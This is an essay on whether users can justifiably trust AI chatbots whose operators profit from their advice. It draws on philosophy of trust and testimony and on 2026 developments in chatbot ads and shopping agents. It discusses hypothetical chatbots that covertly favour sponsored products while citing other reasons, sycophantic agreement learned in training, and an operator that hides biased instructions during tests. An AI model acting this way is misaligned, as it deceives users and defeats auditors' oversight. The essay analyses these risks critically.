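# Whether it is justified to trust machines that seem intelligent and impartial when their interests may differ from the user's

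## Trust, reliance and the interests behind a machine's advice

People now ask AI chatbots for advice on money, health, work and shopping. A chatbot often has more information about the subject than the person asking, and it seems to have no stake in the answer, but the firm that built or runs it often does. Much of this problem is old, since doctors, brokers and shop assistants can also have a stake in their advice. But a chatbot does not itself profit from its advice, and the user usually can't see who stands to gain.

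A person with $10,000 to invest for twenty years asks a chatbot which of two savings funds to buy. Fund A follows a share index and charges 0.2% a year. Fund B has a manager who picks shares, and charges 0.9%. The chatbot discusses the merits of each in an even tone and recommends Fund B. The saver does not know that the chatbot's operator, the firm that offers it to the public, receives part of Fund B's annual charge and nothing from Fund A. If both funds earn 5% a year before charges, Fund A leaves her with about $25,500 and Fund B with about $22,300. But if the manager beats the index by more than about 0.7 percentage points a year, Fund B is the better buy and the chatbot was right, whatever the reason for its answer. The saver asked the chatbot because she cannot judge the manager herself.

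### Reliance, trust and confidence

To rely on something is to act or believe on the expectation that it will perform as it has before, as people do with alarm clocks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the philosopher Richard Holton holds that people can rely on something happening without being certain that it will, as long as they plan on it. The saver relies on the chatbot if she buys Fund B because its earlier answers about her tax return and mortgage turned out to be right.

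Most philosophers think trust is reliance with something added, but they disagree about what. Annette Baier distinguishes the two by how people react when let down, since we are disappointed when an alarm clock breaks but feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise. By that test, the saver trusted the chatbot, or the firm behind it, if she would feel betrayed to learn of the hidden commission even in a year when Fund B did well.

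Baier argues that trust adds an expectation of goodwill to reliance, so the person who trusts counts on the other to act out of care for them. Russell Hardin appeals to self-interest instead. On his view, a trustworthy person takes the other's interests into account because they want to keep the relationship going. Other philosophers say the added element is a commitment or a moral obligation. Some theorists add nothing and treat trusting someone as judging that the risk of relying on them is low, though critics object that this erases the difference between trust and reliance. The choice matters for machines because a chatbot is very unlikely to have goodwill, while a company that depends on returning customers might well meet Hardin's condition. A working definition that allows for both goodwill and commitment is that to trust an adviser is to rely on it and also expect it to be well disposed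 or committed to the user, so that betrayal is possible.

Trust usually concerns a particular task, so the saver might sensibly trust a chatbot to explain compound interest but not to choose her fund. The need for trust also shrinks as evidence grows, a point that Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) draw from the philosophical literature in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* If she reads both funds' documents and works out the charges herself, she has to trust the chatbot with less.

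Confidence is a third attitude, and it rests on institutions. A surgical patient may know nothing about the surgeon's motives, but knows that there are licences, professional rules and courts. Manzini and colleagues call this "assured reliance". They advise basing a relationship on guarantees rather than trust when people cannot form beliefs about the other side's motives and the other side may legitimately have competing aims. This advice applies to the saver, who could have confidence in the chatbot without any view of its character or its owner's, provided that it was actually subject to such rules and inspections.

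Trust can be reasonable given what a person knows, and it can be well placed because the adviser is in fact trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first kind "justified" and the second "well-grounded". Suppose the operator has built a fair chatbot and the saver trusts it because it has a friendly manner. Her trust is well placed, but she has no good reason for it. If instead she trusts a chatbot because she has read an independent auditor's clean report, and the auditor missed a hidden instruction to favour Fund B, her trust is justified but misplaced. Manzini and colleagues concede that what matters in the end is whether the adviser deserves the trust. But because people have to act on the evidence they have, they ask whether that evidence makes it reasonable for the user to trust. They also choose the less demanding version of this question, which is whether a person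 may reasonably trust, rather than whether it would be a mistake not to.

A good result therefore does not show that trusting the advice was justified. Fund B could do well for twenty years even if the saver had no good reason to trust the chatbot on the day she asked.

### Where the interests come from

A conflict of interest exists when the best advice for the user differs from the advice that is best for the developer, the operator or a sponsor. (The developer is the firm that trains the underlying model, and the operator is the firm that adds its own instructions and offers the model to users. They may be the same company.) Having a conflict is not itself wrongdoing, since an adviser can have one and still give honest advice. By this definition, the commission alone does not mean that the saver faces a conflict. She faces one only if Fund A is better for her, because if Fund B is better,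 she and the operator gain from the same recommendation. She cannot tell whether there is a conflict without already knowing which fund is better for her, which is the question she asked.

Impartial advice does not depend on what the operator earns from it. If the same conversation took place with the payments swapped, so that the operator earned from Fund A and got nothing from Fund B, an impartial adviser would make the same recommendation, though it could be wrong both times.

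A machine's interests are the outcomes toward which its training, its instructions or its owner's business push its advice. A machine can have interests in this sense without wanting anything, just as a shop scale that reads fifty grams heavy works in the shopkeeper's favour. Someone can check for such a push by changing who gains and seeing whether the recommendation changes. The check works equally well whether or not the machine is conscious.

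The most obvious source of conflicting interests is the firm's own business. An operator can use standing instructions, which users normally never see, to tell the chatbot to favour Fund B whenever both funds are suitable. No outsider has to pay for this, since a bank could do it for a fund it runs itself.

Outsiders can also pay for influence. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of an AI assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit their tastes, when its developer has built it to favour airlines and hotels that pay to reach the user. The sponsor's interests then overlap with the operator's, since the payment is the operator's income. But a sponsor's influence can begin or end with a contract, so a chatbot's good record last year may be a poor guide to its advice this year. Outsiders can also influence a chatbot without paying the operator, and perhaps without the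 operator knowing. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss shoppers trust chatbots. Should they?*, consumer organisations warn of companies planting fake reviews on sites such as Reddit, which chatbots may consult before they make a recommendation.

A system can also pick up tendencies in training that need not profit anyone. Developers adjust a model toward answers that human or automated graders score highly. If graders like answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, and a saver who mentions that she is leaning toward Fund B is told that Fund B is an excellent choice. To expose this fault, a tester would have to vary her stated opinion rather than swap the commissions, because the advice follows her opinion. Manzini and colleagues give a related example of a medical assistant whose developer trained it further on a forum where non-experts discuss their ailments. It would produce convincing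 but unsafe advice, against the developer's wishes. So a firm could give up every commission and sponsor and still run a chatbot whose advice departs from what is good for the user.

### Is it competent, is it impartial, and can the user tell?

Arguments about whether to trust machines often slide between these questions, and an answer to one is a poor guide to the others.

Swissinfo describes a test in which the Swiss Foundation for Consumer Protection asked ChatGPT and Claude which laptop to buy and why. Some of the recommended computers did not exist, and some of the technical details were false. These were failures of competence and probably not of partiality, since no manufacturer profits from recommendations of a laptop that doesn't exist. The saver's chatbot could have the opposite fault. It might correctly compute the effect of charges over twenty years and still recommend Fund B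 because of the commission. Its skill would then make things worse for her, because its reasons for choosing Fund B would be well chosen and hard to fault. A high score on a finance examination shows that a system can find the right answer, but not that it will give that answer when a commission favours a different one.

Whether a user can tell if a machine is impartial depends on the evidence she has. Manzini and colleagues point out that developers know far more than users about how an assistant works, what it optimises for and which checks it has passed. The saver sees only one conversation and cannot rerun it with the commissions swapped to see whether the advice changes. Even if an operator built a wholly impartial chatbot, she would still lack good reason to trust it, because she could not distinguish it from a partial one. Swissinfo reports that users nonetheless tend to see chatbots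 as neutral advisers.

### Advertising and buying agents in 2026

The savings fund is invented, but the commercial setting is real and recent. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, an October 2026 post by its maker, OpenAI. The company was long wary of advertising. According to the marketing news site Storyboard18, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea of ads integrated into AI answers "uniquely unsettling" in May 2024 and said advertising should be a last resort.

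OpenAI changed course in January 2026. The company's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) gave the cost of wide access as the reason and set out principles for the ads. The central one is "answer independence", which means that ads do not influence answers and appear separately under a clear label. Tests began in the United States on February 9 for logged-in adults on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. More expensive plans carry no ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company picks ads by matching what advertisers submit to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past reactions to ads. Conversations therefore influence which ads appear, even though ads are not supposed to influence the conversation. OpenAI also keeps ads away from sensitive or regulated topics, and its examples include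 health, mental health and politics but not savings.

OpenAI's advertising business grew fast, reaching $1 billion a year in annualized revenue by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October it covered 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had tried it. Over the same months the ad labels became harder to spot. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* describes a change from a shaded box with "sponsored" across the top to a format with no box and a label to the side. An OpenAI spokesperson told the outlet that the ads remain distinct from the answers and that people should not have to guess.

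An answer can stay impartial with a labelled ad beneath it, and OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason to keep its promise, since users who catch it cheating may leave. But for now users have mainly that promise to go on. The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* describes the company's privacy assurances as stated principles, not audited facts. Francesco Salvi, a researcher who studies persuasion by chatbots, made a similar point about the answers to Swissinfo. He said it is difficult to trust that the chatbot will not try to manipulate people without a structural separation from advertising and outside auditors who can inspect the model. OpenAI's own reassurance, in a March update to the February post, was that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This finding does not show whether users have good reason to trust ChatGPT.

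Personal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, can go beyond giving advice and act on it. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presented one in September 2026, and OpenAI launched its own, Dots, the same month. Parvez's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026) notes that both can access a user's emails, logins and calendar. Dots can order groceries, and American subscribers to the Plus plan can authorise purchases through it, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half.

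Shopping is the most common use of Muse, at an average of $200 a purchase, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on the transactions it handles, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, an account of the company's October earnings call. Whether the fees create a conflict depends on how Meta sets them. If the fee were the same on every sale, Meta would have no reason to prefer one seller to another, though it would still gain when people buy something. If some sellers pay more than others, or some pay nothing, Meta has a reason to favor those that pay more, like the saver's operator.

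### Four positions

Philosophers and economists disagree about how the saver should treat a machine's advice. Some hold that when a machine has a clearly better record than she does in some field, she should let its verdict replace her own reasoning. Others say she can rely on a dependable machine but cannot properly trust it, because it has no goodwill or commitment to offer and so cannot betray her. Manzini and colleagues accept trust in a machine only if the assistant and its developer are both competent and aligned with her interests. A fourth position treats the recommendation as evidence from a source that may be biased, so she should move somewhat toward Fund B, but less than she would for an adviser with nothing to gain.

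## The case for deferring to machines with a better record

If a machine answers some kind of question correctly more often than the saver does, she has a simple reason to believe whatever it tells her about such questions. Mixing in her own less accurate judgment would make her wrong more often. This argument depends only on the machine's accuracy, not on its goodwill or commitments, so it is easy to apply to AI systems. However, it leaves out who pays for the advice.

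### The track-record argument

The argument comes from political philosophy. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, held that authorities perform a service for the people they direct. Swimmers who obey a lifeguard's order to leave the water are safer than swimmers who judge the currents for themselves, but only if they stop judging the currents once they hear the order. Raz called such an order a "pre-emptive" reason because it replaces the swimmers' own reasons rather than adding to them. He later took the same view of expert advice. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes Raz as writing that unless he lets the advice pre-empt his own assessment of the evidence, "I do not benefit from it."

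In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski summarises a full version of this theory for belief. Her preemption thesis is that an authority's belief gives a person a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces the person's other reasons on the matter. People are justified in treating someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that adopting that person's belief is more likely to lead them to the truth than working it out themselves. According to Baril's review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski thinks that even thermometers and GPS systems count as authorities in this sense, though other philosophers doubt that a machine can be an authority in any fuller sense.

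Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the idea to AI systems that know a field much better than their users. The argument is that if such a system reliably outperforms you, any "half-measure", such as balancing its answer against your own evidence, risks making you less accurate.

Suppose a machine is right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions and the user is right on 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the machine is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the user gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 63, both are wrong on 3, only the machine is right on 27, and only the user is right on 7. The machine is therefore right on about 79% of the 34 questions where they disagree. If the user always takes the machine's answer, she gets 90 right. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she averages 80, and if she overrules the machine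 on a random quarter of their disagreements, she averages 85.

Her own opinion still has some value. When she and the machine agree, they are right 95% of the time, and when they disagree, the machine is right 79% of the time. If she followed the preemption thesis strictly, she would ignore her own opinion and be 90% confident in both cases. That would be correct if the machine's answer already reflected everything behind her opinion, but if their errors are independent, she would be too confident when they disagree and not confident enough when they agree. The arithmetic therefore supports adopting the machine's answer, but not ignoring her own reasons when she decides how much to bet on that answer or whether to pay for a second opinion.

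Her opinion can even change the answer if she knows which questions she is good at. Suppose she is right 95% of the time about her own plans, such as whether she will need her savings within five years. If the machine is right on 90% of those questions, she is right in about 68% of the cases where they disagree.

### Opaque machines and measured records

Deferring in this way does not require the user to understand how the machine works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend computational reliabilism, a view they developed for computer simulations too complex for anyone to check step by step. They argue that people can be justified in believing the output of an opaque system if the process that produces it is reliable, meaning it gives correct results most of the time. We believe our eyes on similar grounds, though few of us could explain how they work. Lange cites a related argument by Durán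 and Karin Jongsma that trust in AI depends on the reliability of its outputs and doesn't necessarily require transparency. If they are right, the saver's inability to look inside her chatbot is not in itself a problem, as long as somebody has measured how often it is correct.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. The system started with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before making a diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with reference materials and 22% without them, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

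If the errors on the hard cases had been independent, the machine would have been right about nine times in ten when exactly one of the two was right. The errors were probably not independent, since some cases are hard for everyone. Most of this skill came from the underlying language model rather than Microsoft's specialised system. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 78.9% of the hard cases right with only a short prompt, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*.

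Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, included real patients from an emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed physicians. In one case, it correctly flagged a history of lupus as the possible explanation for a patient's condition. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *An advanced AI model outperforms medical diagnosis in a study* (2026), the researchers compared the model with hundreds of doctors on six types of task, but the model worked only from text and could not see or hear the patients.

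How much these records support deference depends on what the user would otherwise do. UA.News notes that Microsoft's comparison left out the specialists who would normally handle such difficult cases. A patient can therefore draw a fairly clear conclusion from the study only if the alternative is a generalist rather than a good specialist.

A good record is also specific to a task. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes research in which models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* illustrates the general point with an astrophysicist who can predict a comet's return far better than a layperson but is no better at seeing that it has appeared in the night sky.

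The reference answers in a benchmark can be wrong too. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases prepared for Microsoft's benchmark corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026).

### Lange's objections and his alternative

Lange accepts that some AI systems may deserve a great deal of deference but denies that their answers should replace the user's own reasons. He adapts three objections from the debate about human experts and argues that each is stronger against machines.

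An authority may lack facts that the user has. Users may assume that a machine with an impressive record has already taken those facts into account, and so discard their own evidence more readily than they would with a human expert. A saver who plans to buy a house in three years might not mention it to a chatbot because she assumes that such a capable chatbot would have asked if it mattered.

Deference can also keep people relying on a bad source. Members of a corrupt community find it hard to reassess the authorities they have learned to trust, and Lange thinks this is worse with machines because they show fewer signs of failure. A human expert may hesitate or visibly break the rules of the profession, while an AI system may do neither and may also influence what else the user reads.

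Lange's remaining objection is that users who defer to an unexplained answer, such as a doctor who accepts a machine's diagnosis, give up their own reasons and get none in return. This applies more to a system that only labels X-rays than to a chatbot, which will give reasons whenever someone asks. But those reasons may leave out what drove the answer. The saver's chatbot gave her several reasons for choosing Fund B, and the commission was not one of them.

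Only the objection about missing facts directly challenges the arithmetic, because when facts are missing, users should sometimes follow their own evidence instead of the machine. Giving up one's own reasons is a real loss, but many patients would accept it in return for a correct diagnosis. The worry about being trapped matters most when users cannot check whether the machine's record is still good, and users of commercial chatbots usually cannot.

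In place of preemption, Lange proposes a total evidence view, on which the machine's answer is one weighty reason that the user combines with her own. In practice this means deferring to a recognised authority by default, but withholding or reconsidering that deference in any of these circumstances:

- The question falls outside the field in which testers have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
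- A comparably reliable person or machine disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange argues that this keeps human experts in practice, since they have to stay alert to these circumstances. He also thinks it supports human oversight of AI on grounds of accuracy, without appeal to moral or political values.

The rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests, because the user still defers unless something is wrong. Grundmann, who defends preemption, holds that an expert's verdict sets aside only the layperson's reasons within the expert's field. Evidence that an adviser is biased or working outside its field concerns the adviser, so someone who shares Grundmann's view could also refuse to defer on those grounds. The two views really disagree about the user's own evidence on the question.

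Philosophers often test that disagreement with absurd advice, such as a doctor's instruction to take 4,000 pills an hour. Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption gives the patient no rational way to refuse. Grundmann replies that people can often reject such advice using knowledge from outside the expert's field, and that some claims that sound absurd to laypeople are true. For example, if you lengthened a rope around the equator by 12 metres, it could stand 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round. But this debate offers little help to the saver, because recommending Fund B is not absurd, and an operator that wants to steer its users has good reason to keep its advice plausible.

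### When a sponsor pays for some of the answers

Lange describes part of the appeal of deferring to machines as their working "without social or economic pressures", which might reduce the conflicts of interest common among human experts. This assumes that the pressures on a firm do not affect its machine's output. That might be true of a scanner that a hospital has bought outright and tests for itself, but it is false of the saver's chatbot, whose operator may earn a commission. Lange recognises elsewhere in the paper that market pressures could make strict standards of reliability seem unrealistic for commercial systems.

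Some accounts of authority require more than accuracy. Lange borrows a definition from Christoph Jäger on which an authority must be both able and prepared to help, and a high test score is evidence only of ability. Baril explains that on Zagzebski's theory, believing something because a speaker said it requires trust in the speaker's sincerity as well as their accuracy. Zagzebski defends a presumption of sincerity on the grounds that each of us naturally tells the truth unless we have a special reason not to, and other people are basically like us. This analogy is weak for a commercial chatbot, and even if it held, a commission is the sort of special reason that would override the presumption.

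The track-record argument omits this requirement, which can lead to mistakes. Suppose a user asks a machine 100 questions, and a sponsor has paid to influence the answers to 20 of them. On those 20, the machine always recommends the sponsor's product, which happens to be the best choice in 8 cases (40%). On the other 80, the machine is right 90% of the time. The user alone would be right 70% of the time on both kinds of question.

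| Whose answer the user follows | Right out of 80 ordinary questions | Right out of 20 sponsored questions | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own on every question | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| The machine's on every question | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| The machine's on ordinary questions, her own on sponsored ones | 72 | 14 | 86 |

The operator could truthfully advertise that its machine is right 80% of the time and that a typical user is right 70% of the time. On the sponsored questions, though, the user would do much better alone. To benefit from this, she has to know which questions are sponsored, and sponsors do not always disclose their involvement. If she can't tell, following the machine on every question still gives her more right answers than ignoring it on every question, as long as sponsors have paid for no more than 40% of the questions, given these accuracy rates. Hidden sponsorship alone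 therefore does not defeat the case for deference.

However, counting right answers treats every question as equally important, and sponsors are likely to pay for influence on questions where there is money to be made. Suppose a wrong answer costs the user $10 on an ordinary question and $1,000 on a sponsored one. Following the machine on every question then costs her $12,080 in mistakes, nearly twice the $6,240 she would lose by relying on her own judgment, even though the machine is right more often.

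Computational reliabilism has the same difficulty, because how reliable a process is depends on how the process is described. In the example, "this chatbot answering questions" is 80% reliable and "this chatbot answering questions on which a sponsor has paid" is 40% reliable, but a sponsored answer fits both descriptions. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every theory that justifies beliefs by the reliability of their source. The narrower description is clearly more useful to someone deciding whether to believe a sponsored answer.

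A good record therefore supports deferring to a machine only on questions similar to those in the record, and two questions about the same subject can differ in who gains from the answer. In Microsoft's simulations, nobody made money from one diagnosis over another, so the 83% score is good evidence of how well the system diagnoses without a conflict of interest. It is much weaker evidence of how well the system would diagnose if a drug company were paying its operator.

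Lange's rule could handle such cases. His condition about systematic bias would justify the saver in withholding deference if she had evidence of the commission, but she has none. His stricter requirement for a system to count as an authority at all protects her instead. Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify, because they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on their reliability and some way for users to detect when something is wrong. A chatbot with a secret commission fails at least the last of these, so on his view the saver should not defer to it by default.

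### Measuring the record where interests conflict

A defender of deference can reply that the argument still holds and the example only shows a bad measurement. If the overall record hides a poor score on sponsored questions, someone should measure that score separately. Suppose the machine is right on 75% of sponsored questions, down from 90% elsewhere. The commission has made its advice worse, but the machine still does better than the user's 70%, so she would usually be wise to follow it. If the machine is right on only 40%, she should not follow it on those questions, however well it does elsewhere.

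This reply seems correct to the extent that such measurements are possible. A conflict of interest is a reason to suspect bad advice, but a good record on questions where the machine's interests differ from the user's is direct evidence against that suspicion.

That record is harder to get than one in diagnosis, where testers can usually compare the machine's answer with a confirmed disease. Nobody will know for twenty years whether Fund A or Fund B was the better buy, and the best holiday depends on the traveller's tastes. Testers can avoid part of this problem by swapping the payments and checking whether the recommendations change, because they don't need to know the right answer to do so. If the recommendations stay the same, and the sponsored questions are no harder than the ordinary ones, the machine's record on ordinary questions is a reasonable guide to its accuracy on sponsored ones.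 If the recommendations change, the testers have found partiality, but they still don't know how often the advice is wrong.

Testers would also need to repeat the tests whenever the sponsors or the instructions changed. They would need to know who is paying, and the operator may be the only one who knows. An operator that recognised a test could suspend the instruction to favour its sponsors until the test was over.

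The saver can do almost none of this herself. If she defers to the chatbot because of its record on conflicted questions, she is also relying on whoever measured that record. She needs reason to think they were competent and had no stake in the result.

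## The case that machines can be relied on but not trusted

Some philosophers accept that a good record can justify the saver in relying on a chatbot, but deny that she can properly trust it. They would say so even if it had never given a wrong answer, because they think trust requires the trusted party to have something that no machine has.

### The category-error argument

The argument begins with Baier's view that trust adds goodwill to reliance. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) quotes her description of trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* summarises two later accounts. Karen Jones holds that trustworthy people treat the fact that someone is counting on them as "a reason for acting as counted on". Katherine Hawley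 holds that trusting people means taking them to have made a commitment and relying on them to fulfil it.

The next step in the argument is the claim that only an agent, something with motives or the ability to take on obligations, can have goodwill, respond to being counted on or make a commitment, and that a chatbot is not an agent. On this view, if the saver trusts the chatbot, she makes what philosophers call a category mistake, because she credits it with something it could not have. Trusting a crooked broker is a different kind of mistake, since brokers can be honest. Trusting a chatbot is more like calling a thermometer sincere, and it would still be a mistake if the chatbot were more accurate.

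This criticism has reached public policy. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. According to *Keep Trusting*, Thomas Metzinger, a member of that group, is among those who have called the notion of trustworthy AI a category mistake.

Baier's version of the argument is the easiest to attack. Onora O'Neill points out that a patient can trust a doctor for their professionalism without expecting goodwill, and Nguyen reports that most theorists have since dropped the emphasis on goodwill. This doesn't make chatbots trustworthy, since they haven't taken on professional duties as a doctor has. But if trust depends on commitment, it can extend to companies, because they can make commitments. OpenAI has promised that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers. On Hawley's account, a user can trust OpenAI to keep that promise, even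 if she can only rely on ChatGPT.

The claim that present machines have no motives is an assumption. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) adopts it but concedes that nobody can be certain. If machines did have motives, trusting a chatbot would no longer be a category mistake, but it could still be unwise, because the chatbot might be as loyal to its operator as a good salesman is to his employer.

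### Whether a machine can assert anything

When a human broker tells the saver that Fund B is better, he is answerable for what he says, and she can complain to him if he misled her. Philosophers call this kind of telling testimony, and they disagree about why it justifies belief. Álvarez and Espinosa describe two of the main views. Reductionists say that the saver needs an independent reason to think the broker reliable, such as his past record. Defenders of the assurance view say that she is justified because the broker presents himself as a guarantor of the truth.

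For a reductionist, the saver needs evidence that the chatbot is reliable whether or not it can assert things. Its ability to assert matters a lot on the assurance view, because if no one vouches for what it says, she has lost one source of justification and has to rely on its record.

Álvarez and Espinosa think that testimony makes sense only among people who are subject to social norms. A person caught misleading others loses their reputation, and wanting to avoid that helps keep people honest. A chatbot has no such wish, so Álvarez and Espinosa do not count its output as testimony. They even reject "quasi-testimony", a term some philosophers use for machine output that resembles testimony. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, go further and argue that machine outputs can justify belief or action only where at least one person accepts responsibility for them.

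That seems too strong. Álvarez and Espinosa mention a boy with chronic pain who had seen 17 doctors and received an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. Probably nobody at OpenAI would have answered for that diagnosis, but it was still a good reason to consult another doctor. Smoke is evidence of fire even though nobody vouches for it. Sparrow and colleagues could reply that a reason to investigate falls short of a justification for believing. That reply is fair for a single unchecked diagnosis, but less convincing for a system that has been right in thousands of similar cases.

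Álvarez and Espinosa also draw on Bernard Williams, who argued in 1973 that machines cannot be insincere. A person of sound mind can believe one thing and say another. But if a machine's output departs from the internal state that normally produces it, Williams thought, the machine has broken down. This leaves out the saver's chatbot, which has not lied and is working as intended when it recommends Fund B, as its operator instructed. Every false output counts as a malfunction only if the machine's makers designed it to produce true ones, and a commission is a reason to doubt that they did.

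Other philosophers want new vocabulary, such as Ori Freiman's term "AI-testimony" for machine outputs that work like testimony. Bell doubts that new terms answer the questions people actually have, such as when to believe a chatbot, and proposes reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, using only the similarities that really hold. The saver, for example, would ask a human broker whether he earned a commission. She could reasonably ask the same question about her chatbot, because a payment can affect its advice through its instructions. But she should not assume that fear of being caught will keep the chatbot honest, as it might a broker.

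### Koskinen's problem for science

Machines cannot answer for their output, and this also causes problems outside commerce. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the fact that scientists depend on work they cannot check. A biologist may lack the training to verify a colleague's statistics, and even with the training she rarely has the time. She has to trust the colleague not to be careless or fraudulent. Peer review and good record-keeping reduce the need for this trust but don't remove it, since someone has to trust the reviewers and the people who keep the records. Koskinen calls this the necessary trust view and finds it convincing.

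Ordinary instruments fit the view well. A scientist does not need to understand her microscope, as long as somebody does and can answer for it. She can trust the people who designed and built it, just as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers rather than the bridge.

Koskinen argues that no person understands some AI systems well enough to take full responsibility for their results. Their calculations are too fast and complex for any human to follow, including the developers. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls this essential epistemic opacity, to distinguish it from opacity that study can remove. Scientists who use such a system to support a claim therefore depend on something that cannot take responsibility for its own results, and no one can take full responsibility on its behalf.

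Koskinen illustrates the danger with an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, colourful patch that anyone could print and place in a scene. When the patch was in view, image classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, almost regardless of what else was in it. Scientists would probably notice if their classifier called a seagull a toaster, but they might miss an equally serious error that was less absurd. Koskinen thinks Durán and Formanek, who defend opaque systems with a good record, describe current practice accurately but ignore the difference between trust and reliance, and so never say who is accountable.

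In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) replies that people can take responsibility for things they do not fully understand. Parents, for example, are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, although they cannot explain everything that goes on in his brain. Scientists don't fully understand their own thinking either, so if full understanding were necessary, nobody could take responsibility for a human scientist's conclusions. Peters thinks it is enough for developers to be able to design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He also warns that Koskinen's stricter standard would give AI companies an excuse for badly tested products.

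The example of the parents doesn't establish what Peters needs, because their duty to pay for a broken window gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says. The comparison with scientists is better, because we believe scientists largely because of their methods and the checks that others make, and developers can put opaque systems through similar checks. *Of Opaque Oracles* gives the real example of AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The paper argues that scientists can rely on such a system if trustworthy researchers have established its reliability through properly conducted tests. Scientists then still need to trust the testers, rather than the system.

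Koskinen was not persuaded, and Peters defended his position again in *Living with Uncertainty*. Koskinen also points out in passing that some systems are opaque only because a business keeps its methods secret, as when a bank won't explain how its software decides on loans. This matters more to the saver than the rest of the debate, because the commission on Fund B is that kind of secret. Even if nobody can follow the chatbot's calculations, whoever wrote the instruction at the operator knows about the payment and could tell her.

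### Trusting the people behind the machine

The bridge suggests a simple reply to the category-error argument. People who say they trust a machine may mean that they trust its makers. Sanford Goldberg takes roughly this view. On his account, a person who feels betrayed by a broken iPhone is really angry with the company that made it.

Nguyen objects that asking about the makers is often a mistake. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know how worn it is, and knowing that the manufacturer meant well helps little. Some machines have also developed beyond their makers' ability to understand or control them.

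Commercial chatbots add a further difficulty, because several firms may shape one answer. The saver might have excellent reasons to trust the developer of the underlying model, which knows nothing about Fund B. Those reasons are not grounds for trusting the operator that instructed the model to recommend the fund. Before she can trust the people behind the machine, she has to find out who they are and which of them can change its advice.

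### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen's own reply is that one kind of trust does not require an agent. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it while putting the question of its reliability out of mind. People trust the ground when they walk across a room thinking about something else. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, they still rely on the ground because they have nothing else to stand on, but they test each step and so do not trust it. This attitude is a general disposition, so people can hold it to different degrees and still have occasional doubts.

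This account also explains how we can feel betrayed by objects. Nguyen thinks that when we stop questioning a thing, we make it part of our own thinking and acting, as we do with our memory or our hands. Many people, for instance, follow their online calendars without question. When such a thing fails, the shock is sharper than disappointment, though Nguyen does not claim that objects deserve moral blame. He presents this unquestioning attitude as a second form of trust, alongside trust in agents.

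This seems to be an accurate description of how people use chatbots. But it shows only that people can trust machines in this sense, not whether the saver should. Koskinen separates these questions, and would want the climber to have good reasons to think the rope is sound before he stops worrying about it. An unquestioning attitude is also what a chatbot operator with something to sell would like its users to have.

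*Caveat Usor* accepts that people can take Nguyen's attitude toward AI systems but advises them to combine it with vigilance, a readiness to start questioning again when signs of malfunction or unreliability appear. Vigilance does not include looking for such signs, since a person who is looking for them has already stopped trusting. It would protect the saver against a chatbot that recommended nonexistent funds, but would do little about the commission, because a fluent and plausible recommendation of Fund B shows no sign that anything is wrong.

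### Whether a machine can be an authority or an expert

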